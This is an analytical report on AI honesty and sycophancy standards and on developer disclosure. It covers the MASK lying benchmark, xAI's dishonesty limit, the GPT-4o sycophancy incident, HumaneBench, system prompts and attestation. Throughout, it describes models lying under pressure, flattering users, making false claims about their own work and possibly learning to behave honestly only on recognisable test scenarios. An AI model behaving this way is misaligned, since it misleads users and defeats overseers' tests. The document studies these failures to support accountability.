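| Expressing uncertainty accurately | Ask for a confidence score with each answer and compare it with how often the answers are right | A model can give sensible percentages in a test and still sound too sure in conversation |
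| Not manipulating | Send the same request from a calm customer and an anxious one, and compare the sales pressure | Slight steering may show up only across many conversations |
| Admitting to being an AI | Ask directly, in many wordings and languages, while the model has a human-sounding persona | Testers must separate sincere questions from role-play |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a test of uncertainty that uses very hard exam questions. The model gives each answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%, and the testers sort the answers into ten equal bands of confidence. Within each band, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the square root of the average squared difference, with more weight on bands that contain more answers. A model that gave 90% confidence every time and was right 30% of the time would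 have an error of 0.60. Grok 4 had an error of 0.58, and Grok 4.20 had an error of 0.19 in its ordinary mode. The calculation uses only the model's stated confidence and the answer key, so it doesn't require a theory of what the model believes.

### How the MASK test detects a lie

Richard Ren and colleagues published MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) in 2025 to distinguish lying from error. It tests whether a model knowingly contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, a post introducing MASK, gives professional communication and the reporting of statistics as typical settings. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the three-step procedure.

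First, the testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, they might make it the spokesman for a toy company, instruct it to protect the brand, and have a journalist ask whether the company has ever recalled a toy. Second, they ask about the same fact in a separate conversation with no brand to protect. If the model consistently answers that there was a recall, they treat this as its belief. Third, they compare that belief with what the model said as spokesman, and if it denied the recall, it lied.

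The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. It does not directly measure how often the model lies in ordinary conversation, because the questions deliberately apply pressure. If the model declines to comment or changes the subject, the testers record no lie. They also record no lie if the model's answers vary when it is not under pressure, because they then have no consistent belief to compare with. A developer could therefore lower the rate by making its model more evasive or less consistent.

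MASK may also penalise behaviour that some developers allow. In the toy company example, the pressure to protect the brand comes from an operator, and a model that closely follows such instructions might score badly without breaking its developer's rules. This is less likely for Claude, because the honesty rule in Anthropic's constitution protects anyone Claude interacts with.

*The MASK Benchmark*, another post about the test, reports that telling models in the system prompt to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12%, but they still lied in many cases. An assessor therefore needs to know which system prompt the tested model had and whether customers get the same one.

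### xAI's limit of one in two

On 20 August 2025 xAI published its safety framework, the Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025), which required a system to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before deployment. xAI placed this requirement under loss of control, reasoning that a deceptive model may be harder to control. Checking a model against it takes little judgement because MASK is a public test and the threshold is fixed at 50%. Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, had a dishonesty rate of 43%.

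The next score was far over the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gave a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI still released the model, and the card does not mention the limit. It says xAI intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It suggests that safety training may have contributed to the high rate by teaching the model to answer every query that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

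People often report this explanation as a claim that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher describes it that way in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises. In its card, xAI argues only that the result was not worrying. Either version has some merit, because a test about spokesmen and statistics may be a poor guide to how a model writes code. But the framework made no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledges in the same card that customers could use this one for general chat. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts by itself, as coding models do. xAI broke the commitment as it was published. If it thought MASK was the wrong test for coding models, it should have written an exception before the release.

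A second release may also have exceeded the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) introduced a model that can answer with or without reasoning first. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in Microsoft's catalogue of models it sells access to, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. These figures come from Microsoft, not xAI. If they are correct, Grok 4 Fast, which is not a coding model, exceeded the limit when answering without reasoning.

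Grok 4.1 followed in November. xAI's card lists its dishonesty rate as 49% with reasoning and 46% without, though Gallagher gives the 49% as an honesty rate. With reasoning, the model passed by one percentage point, but the margin of error is about three points either way if the test's 1,000 questions are treated as a sample of similar situations. In the card, xAI credits honesty training with reducing the model's lying, yet both versions had higher dishonesty rates than Grok 4.

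| Model | Card or release | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 47% (Microsoft's figure) |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 63% (Microsoft's figure) |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | MASK | 46% |
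| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

In December 2025 xAI (2025) replaced the framework with one written to comply with California's new law, but kept the same limit. The next model, Grok 4.20, scored well below it, but on a "modified version" of MASK that the card does not describe. xAI reported no MASK score for Grok 4.20's other mode, in which several agents work together, because the test's instructions interfered with those of the individual agents. The framework did not specify what should happen when the test could not be run on a system.

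The limit no longer appears in the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. Its section on loss of control refers to "a set of benchmarks" without naming MASK or giving a number. Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) called the MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reported a rate nearly three times as high as Grok 4.5's, though still very low. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since released Grok 4.7. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, describes its scores for refusing dangerous requests in biology and hacking but mentions none for honesty.

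The score fell from 27% to 0.67%, but xAI changed the grading between the two results. MASK-Rectified does not count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. This is reasonable, since an actor who denies a murder on stage has not lied. But it leaves a lot to the grader's judgment, because a spokesman for a toy company is playing a role too. The Grok 4.5 card gives no score under the old grading, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from the model and how much from the new rule.

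### Training to the test

A numerical limit gives a developer a reason to train for the test, and this is easy with MASK because its 1,000 scenarios are public. A model could learn to recognise scenes with a spokesman and a journalist, answer truthfully there, and lie as before elsewhere. xAI warned in its 2025 frameworks that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When training Grok 4.20, xAI used another model to judge bad behaviour, including deception, and reduced the reward accordingly. Such training can make a model more honest, but it could also teach the model to lie in ways the judge misses.

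The limit may also have been set on the wrong measure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the kind of danger the framework was meant to address. A model that planned to escape its developer's control could presumably still be truthful about ordinary subjects such as toy recalls.

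One reply is that a limit on dishonesty should encourage training for honesty. The training does harm only if the model becomes more honest on the test but not elsewhere. Testers could detect this with secret scenarios of the same kind, where the model would lie much more often than in the public ones. Real conversations, which the Example AI clause samples, are even harder to train for because they vary so much.

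A developer can also use several tests that fail in different ways. The Grok 4.5 card includes FalseClaimBench, which compares a coding agent's claims about its work with the files it leaves behind. Grok 4.5 lied on fewer than 1% of the MASK-Rectified questions, but only 84% of its reports on FalseClaimBench were fully true. The two rival models that xAI tested did worse, at 59% and 38%. Some of the false reports may have been honest mistakes, but they would still mislead a customer who relied on them.

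Removing the number would also make it harder for outsiders to tell when a developer has broken its commitment. They could see that Grok Code Fast 1 broke xAI's commitment only because xAI had published a limit and a score on the same test. The limit was lax and the test was narrow, but a stricter limit would fix the first problem and more tests would reduce the second. Since June 2026, xAI has published better scores on more kinds of dishonesty, but it has not said what score would lead it to hold a model back.

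## What do published standards require on engagement and flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It overlaps with dishonesty, but a model that encourages someone to quit their job after one bad day may not have said anything false. Flattery can also be good for business, because people tend to return to an assistant that takes their side. Companies have therefore made promises about flattery and engagement together. Many of the engagement promises concern the company's aims, which are harder to check than what its model says.

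### How approval becomes flattery

Late in training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals may include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users liked it. Users sometimes like a reply because it agrees with them.

A developer can unintentionally train a model to flatter users by giving their approval too much weight in the reward. In an invented example, a user shows the model a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.95. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply earns more, by 0.82 to 0.75. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering reply earns more, by 0.80 to 0.74. The flattering reply overtakes the candid one when approval's share passes about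 31%.

A company can also get this result without training for engagement. If it tests several versions of a model on its users and releases the one that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever brings them back, which may include flattery. It could still truthfully say that it never trained a model to increase the time users spend with it.

Dependence is harder to trace. A person who always gets agreement from a chatbot has less reason to discuss an idea with a friend, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can tailor its agreement to that person. In a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in 2025, those who used the chatbot more each day also reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers did not assign people to use it more or less, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

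### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained what happened in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked good individually, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

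The update then went through review, and its results on automated tests were generally good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Judging by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, the users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because the test results and user feedback were good.

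The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

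OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to explain the known limitations of every update, large or small, which anyone can check by reading the release notes. The promise to block launches has no threshold, such as how many testers must object, but an auditor with access could check whether OpenAI records their objections and who overrules them.

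The explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company called it an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or the results of the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal.

### What companies promise

OpenAI has made the most direct promise about time spent. In August 2025 it said it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, rather than by time or clicks. In January 2026, when it announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT, it said it did not optimise for time spent. This matters more now that OpenAI sells advertising, because people who stay longer can see more ads. OpenAI also promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would not show ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18.

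Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising and would explain its reasons if that changed. Its constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Some reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection; someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. An assessor could ask users a month later whether they were happy with how much they relied on Claude, but the constitution does not require this. The rules also apply to Claude's behavior, so Anthropic could follow them and still choose between product designs by how often people return.

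Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has discouraged replies that isolate people from others or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. Outsiders can easily check that these reminders appear, but the reminders are weak evidence about the rest of the product, because a company could show them and still design everything else to keep people talking.

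The promises about minors also mostly concern product features. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of young users. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), forty attorneys general then warned the court that the company's limits for minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them.

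### What outsiders asked for

Three former federal consumer-protection officials published 17 proposals on sycophancy through Georgetown Law in November 2025. They wanted companies to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety, name the executives responsible for sycophancy, and stop paying leaders for design choices that retain users at the expense of safety. They also asked companies to keep public logs of incidents and respond to high-risk outputs within a set time, such as 24 hours. They doubted that companies would adopt such measures voluntarily, because doing so could reduce revenue.

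State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in the United States, wrote to AI companies twice in 2025. In August, 44 of them warned companies about chatbots that harm children. Their letter ended "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*), but proposed no specific enforcement action.

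The December letter was more detailed. Forty-two attorneys general sent it to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI's owner, and asked them to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The attorneys general seem to have drawn on Georgetown's list, since one request that Gizmodo quotes, to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", matches a Georgetown proposal word for word.

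They also took their definition of a sycophantic output, which Inside Investigator quotes, from OpenAI's list of what GPT-4o had done wrong, including the phrase "in ways that were not intended". That phrase made sense in an apology but is a poor fit for a standard, because a company that deliberately fueled its users' anger could argue that the definition didn't cover it.

| Subject | Georgetown's proposal | Attorneys general, December 2025 | Closest known company promise |
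|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and safety | Separate the decisions | The same | OpenAI says it puts users' trust ahead of revenue, but promises no separation |
| Responsibility | Named executives, and pay that does not reward flattery | Named executives | None specific to sycophancy |
| Tests | Publish results before release | Test before release | OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process |
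| Outside checks | Independent audits, ideally by government agencies | Independent audits | The Joint Commitment of September 2026 includes an external assessor, but does not mention flattery |
| Recall | Withdraw a product if the company cannot stop dangerous flattery | Recall procedures | None with a stated threshold, though OpenAI did withdraw the GPT-4o update |
| Users | Tell people who received harmful replies, with examples | Warnings, and notices to affected users | No individual notices |

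No company is known to have accepted the December list. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and that Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI's sycophancy tests and break reminders meet some of the concerns, but OpenAI announced both before the letter. Joint letters like this have no legal force, as Gizmodo pointed out, though they can help a state argue later that it warned a company.

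Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and five of them had signed the December letter. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable and engaging, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry and that no system can be perfect.

### California's companion-chatbot law

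California, which did not sign the December letter, already had a law on the subject. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some bots, including those that only do customer service. It probably covers some general assistants, though a company could dispute whether its product fits the definition.

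The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

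The three-hour rule can be audited because a tester can open an account for a 15-year-old, keep a conversation going and check whether the reminder appears. But it requires very little, since a child can talk for almost three hours without seeing a reminder, and it applies only to users whom the operator knows to be minors.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, and to submit to regular outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill. California can therefore penalise a company for leaving out a reminder, but the law does not stop the company from designing its chatbot to maximise the time people spend on it.

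### What HumaneBench found

Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation in the United States, published HumaneBench in November 2025 to test whether models' replies serve users' interests. In one of its 800 scenarios, a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. The benchmark's developers score replies from −1 to 1 against eight principles, including healthy relationships and respect for the user's attention.

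Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* reports how 14 models answered with no special instructions, with instructions to put human well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it. All of them scored above 0.5 without special instructions and improved by 17% on average when told to put well-being first. When told to disregard it, 71% became actively harmful and only three continued to perform well.

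Later reports give different numbers. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*, which draws on the developers' blog, counts 15 models. Ten became harmful and four held up: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Since 71% of 14 is also ten, the developers seem to have added one model that passed.

It is not obvious that a model should fail for following an instruction to disregard well-being. Rumage (2025) reports in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* that the developers wanted to simulate how a user might steer a model. But a lonely user who wants company is not asking the model to ignore their interests. The condition is more useful as a test of what another business could do with the model. A company that sells virtual girlfriends, for example, might want the reply Gemini 3 gave when told to disregard the principles. Asked whether it had feelings,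 it responded by asking whether the user felt "that spark when we talk, too".

The models also did badly on respect for attention even without any such instruction. They encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation instead of suggesting a break. Rumage describes a case in which a simulated user asked GPT-4o to delete their personal information, and the model replied that it used the data to make their conversations "unique and tailored just for you".

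#### One reply and an AI judge

HumaneBench scores a single reply to each scenario, but flattery often builds up gradually over a conversation. A prompt can state that the user has been chatting for hours, but that conversation never took place. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a later test with 48,540 simulated conversations and ten models. In one conversation, a model first gave balanced advice about a job offer, which would have passed a single-reply test, then told the user to turn the offer down after the user pressed for a definite answer.

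In emotional conversations, the models tested in ImpactBench avoided asking for more engagement only 1.7% of the time. This result depends heavily on what counts as asking, since a friend who says "do you want to talk about it?" is also inviting more conversation. The MIT team designed the conversations as stress tests and warns that the scores do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

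AI models scored the replies for HumaneBench, because people would take a long time to read thousands of them. The judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all made by companies whose models were being tested. Two of the three were also among the four models that held up. A judge may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own, and one trained on users' approval may score flattery as politeness. Google's models did badly, so the judges did not simply reward their makers, but all three could still miss the same faults.

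The MIT team had a panel of outside experts check ImpactBench's AI judge on a sample of conversations, and the panel's majority view matched the judge's 83% of the time. But the experts often disagreed with each other, and on some behaviours their agreement was barely better than chance. At Mpathic, a company that tests how chatbots handle mental health, trained psychologists hold the conversations themselves, but Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) notes that leading AI developers pay the company for advice. An auditor who used any of these tests would need to publish who judged the replies and how often the judges disagreed.

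### How to check what a company optimises for

Building Humane Technology took the low scores on attention to suggest that models "are trained to maximize engagement", but the scores don't establish this. A model might end every reply with a question because its developer rewarded long sessions, or because the people who rated its replies found questions polite. The replies could be identical, but only the first developer would have broken a promise not to optimise for time spent. A company could also keep that promise and still release a model that flatters users excessively. OpenAI attributed the flattery in its GPT-4o update to rewarding users' approval, not time spent.

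An auditor would therefore need records from inside the company. Three kinds matter most:

- **Product metrics.** These include the numbers that teams report to management, the measures that decide A/B tests, and the targets that affect people's pay.
- **Training rewards.** The auditor needs the list of signals, the weight of each one, and the data behind any model that predicts what users will like.
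- **Launch decisions.** These records should include the versions the company rejected, the objections that staff raised, and who made the final choice.

For GPT-4o, these records would have contained the usage patterns, the thumbs-up signal and the testers' doubts. Chatting with the model could have revealed the flattery within minutes, but not this information.

An auditor can also use the records to run a statistical test. Suppose the auditor finds 20 past A/B tests in which two versions were about equally accurate and helpful, but people spent longer with one of them. If the company ignored time spent, it should have released the longer-use version about half the time. Chance would be a poor explanation for releasing it in 17 or more cases, since the probability of that is only about 1 in 800. The company might still have had another reason, such as speed or cost, and the launch records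 should show whether it did.

The Georgetown paper also proposes asking companies how often safety reviews had overridden revenue goals in the past year. A company that reported no such cases might have had no conflicts between the two, or might have put revenue first every time.

There is a reasonable argument against treating time spent with a chatbot as a sign of manipulation, because people spend more time with a tool when it is useful. A student who works through a difficult proof with a chatbot for three hours may have spent the evening well. But users also stay longer when a model needs five attempts at a task instead of one. Since long use can reflect either a helpful model or a poor one, and a sudden fall in use can be the first sign that an update has broken something, it would be a mistake to forbid companies from measuring time spent.

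A better promise would restrict how companies use engagement data. For example, a company could promise that no training reward, launch criterion or bonus will depend on time spent, messages sent or return visits. It could still monitor these numbers for signs of trouble, and an auditor with access to the records could check whether it kept the promise. But this wording would have allowed the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update, so the promise should also limit the weight of users' approval in training and require a test for flattery whenever that weight changes.

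## What must developers disclose about their systems?

Outsiders rarely see the records that would show what a company optimises for, so they have to rely on what it publishes. Developers have few legal duties to disclose this information. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU requires developers to mark AI-generated content. Developers that sign the EU's code for general-purpose models give their model specs and system prompts to regulators, but not to the public. Most other disclosure is voluntary.

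The Future of Life Institute compared nine developers using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a detailed model spec, and only Anthropic and xAI had published the system prompts of their products. The table lists four other kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | What an outsider can check with it | Leading developers that publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Model spec | Whether the developer intended a given behaviour | OpenAI and Anthropic; Meta has promised one |
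| System prompt | What the company tells its model to do, and when that changes | Anthropic for its Claude apps; xAI for Grok, with no update between December 2025 and June 2026 |
| System card | Which tests the developer ran, and the results | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others |
| Underlying model | Which spec and system card apply to another company's product | Depends on the company that sells the product |
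| Business model | Who pays, and whether that could bias the answers | OpenAI has announced advertising in ChatGPT; Anthropic says Claude has none |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Whether a picture, recording or text came from a given company's system | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have signed an EU code on marking |

System cards are common for chat models but rare for agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 agents. Only four had their own system cards, and the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. The underlying model's card is a poor substitute, because an agent can cause harm through actions a chatbot can't take, such as sending emails.

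### Model specs and evidence that models follow them

A model spec helps outsiders tell whether a model's behavior is a fault or a policy. When ChatGPT flatters someone, for example, the spec shows that OpenAI did not intend it. If a model has no spec, users can only guess whether its developer intended the behavior.

The text a developer publishes may not be the one it uses. Anthropic published a constitution of 58 principles in May 2023. In 2025, someone extracted a much longer document about Claude's character from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. Anthropic had used this document in training, but it did not publish a new constitution until January 2026. For a time, the public constitution was apparently not the main text that shaped Claude.

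Even an up-to-date spec shows only what the developer wants. Chan, who works at the research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers also publish evidence of whether their models follow it:

1. The system card gives test results for every behaviour in the spec, or explains why there are none. If the spec divides honesty into smaller rules, such as not lying and expressing uncertainty, the results do too.
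2. After release, the developer keeps measuring how well the model follows the spec and publishes the results in regular reports, updated system cards or a live dashboard.
3. The developer keeps a public record of significant violations. Each entry covers how serious the violation was, how the company investigated and fixed it, and what it changed afterwards.
4. The developer describes its processes for making the model follow the spec. These might include a target level of adherence, an employee responsible for it, the measurements that would lead the company to withdraw a model, and protection against unauthorised changes to the system prompt.

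The first item would expose gaps in existing system cards. Chan's example is the card for GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model. The card discusses how the model avoids destroying data but includes no clear test of whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. Results after release matter because tests before release can miss problems that appear only in very long conversations. Users can't be relied on to report every violation, since someone a model has manipulated may not notice.

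Meta has promised something close to the first item. The second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework commits the company to publishing a model spec that covers honesty, refusals and whether a model accepts being shut down, and then to reporting how well its models follow the spec. The Future of Life Institute had found no such spec by June.

Chan raises several objections to his own proposal. A company could misreport its results or get them wrong. The most important processes, such as how it generates training data, may be too commercially sensitive to publish, and a list of the measurements it monitors could help attackers get around them. The scores may be hard to interpret. Raising compliance from 95% to 98% removes 60% of the violations, which matters a lot for a rule about suicide and very little for one about formatting. Two developers may test the same rule differently, and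 a low score may only mean that the behaviour is hard to train. A company that had secretly trained its model to serve someone's interests would not put that in the spec, so a perfect score would not rule out such training.

Publishing the scores could make specs worse, because a developer that expects a bad result might make the rule vaguer or leave it out. Chan replies that developers could still work on difficult behaviours internally and describe them publicly once they succeed. But the public would then know least about the rules that models break most often. A dated archive of old versions would help by letting anyone see if a rule disappeared soon after a bad result. OpenAI already dates the versions of its spec.

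### System prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and phone apps, and later changes to them, since August 2024. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic had added a long section against reproducing lyrics to the newer prompt, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it. According to an AI-written summary in Willison's archive, it had also removed rules that told Claude not to invite people to keep talking. Anyone checking Anthropic's promises on engagement should ask about this reported removal, but it doesn't show that Claude now encourages longer conversations. Anthropic may have trained the model not to give such invitations, making the rules unnecessary.

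The published prompts are incomplete. They exclude those for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, and those that businesses write when they build on Claude. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that lets it end abusive conversations, it described detailed rules that were not in the published prompt. According to its reply, extra blocks of instructions are added for particular features. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but the Future of Life Institute also notes that the published prompts lack descriptions of Claude's tools.

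xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in 2025, after unauthorised changes had led the chatbot to censor political criticism in February and make racially charged statements in May. It promised to keep them up to date. In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation. Late on 7 July, an update to other code had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Chan describes the incident as an unauthorised change to the system prompt, but xAI blamed the code update.

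One of the instructions that xAI blamed for the incident was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reported that this instruction did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so someone reading them during the incident would have found nothing wrong. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. That would be an improvement, but it might not have revealed this error if the old instructions came from code outside the prompt file.

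The public copy of xAI's prompts later seemed to fall out of date. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had last updated it in December, although xAI had released Grok 4.20 since then. In April, Willison (2026) had already called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products. Outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had left its prompts unchanged for six months or had changed them without publishing the new versions.

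### Proving which prompt is in use

Chan suggests that developers could solve this problem with hardware-signed attestation, in which a computer chip produces signed evidence of what software it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a version of the method for safety filters. Applied to a system prompt, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes the prompt and the software that passes it to the model.
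2. A server loads both into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the server's operating system cannot alter. The processor calculates a hash of them, a short code that works like a fingerprint and changes if a single character changes.
3. The processor signs the hash with a protected key, and a certificate from the hardware's provider shows that the key is genuine.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with one calculated from the published files. If they match, the server started with the published prompt.

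The signed evidence can also include a hash of the user's message and the model's reply. This ties the evidence to one conversation, so the company can't show inspectors one server while sending everyone else to another.

Attestation might have exposed the Grok error, depending on what the hash covered. If the hash had covered only the prompt file, and other code had added the old instructions later, the check would have passed. The hash would have to cover all the code that assembles the final prompt. Some of the prompt's text changes legitimately. Claude's prompt, for example, includes the current date. The developer would have to attest to a template and the rules for filling it in.

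The software must also be reproducible, so that anyone who builds it from the published source code gets exactly the same program. Otherwise, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out, a user can see that some fixed software is running but not which software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the protected hardware, the list of approved hashes and the manufacturer's system for authenticating its chips. A matching hash also doesn't show whether the model obeys the prompt.

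Cost is another obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (2025) introduced a prototype that runs safety tests inside protected hardware and lets users confirm that they are using the model that passed. It cost 2.2 times as much as running the tests on an ordinary processor, though that figure may be a poor guide for leading models, which run on specialised chips. Cohere, a Canadian developer, already sells an encrypted service that uses the technique to let customers verify its code before they send any data. No leading developer is known to use attestation to prove that its published system prompt is the real one.

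### Why instructions are not evidence of behaviour

*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators should not treat a system prompt as evidence that a model is safe. An instruction's effect can depend on its wording, the length of the conversation and the model. A regulator that approved prompts would be certifying the developer's intentions. A developer could also write a prompt that satisfies the regulator and use further training to make the model behave differently.

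Instructions to a model can also be ambiguous. US federal buyers want models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but an instruction to seek the truth could mean citing sources, stating uncertainty or rejecting a false premise. A model responds to such words according to patterns from its training rather than the understanding that people partly share.

If xAI's explanation of the July incident is right, prompts still matter, because a few old sentences in Grok's prompt were enough to change its behaviour within hours. But someone reading those sentences might have predicted rudeness rather than praise for Hitler. Neumann and colleagues accept that records of prompts are useful if they show who approved each change, why, and what happened in tests before and after it. They want developers to repeat those tests, in several languages and settings, whenever the prompt changes.

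### Products built on another company's model

A bank's customers can't tell which model spec or system card is relevant to the bank's AI assistant unless they know which model the assistant uses. Consumer Reports' transparency principle for AI financial products requires the company to state whether it relies on a third party's model and to name the provider. The *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* from Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on human rights, would also have the company explain how it has modified the model.

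Both documents cover the business model. Under the Consumer Reports principle, a company discloses its sources of revenue before or when a customer opens an account, and labels any paid recommendation. Ranking Digital Rights wants companies to disclose whether a service is programmed to steer people towards particular actions, such as clicking a link or revealing personal information. An auditor could compare these statements with the company's contracts and its system prompt.

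Consumer Reports also requires disclosure during the conversation. When the assistant recommends a financial product, it should give the main basis for the recommendation, its limitations and at least one alternative. A generic line such as "this is not investment advice" does not count. The company must also keep users aware that they are dealing with an AI. An assessor can check most of this by reading transcripts. The requirement to put the customer's benefit ahead of revenue is harder to check, but the assessor could test whether the assistant favours products that pay the company a commission over equally good ones that don't.

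Neither document is law. The Ranking Digital Rights document is a draft that covers only text and still images. The group describes its standards as general statements and plans to write precise indicators after consulting civil society groups.

### Marks on AI-generated content

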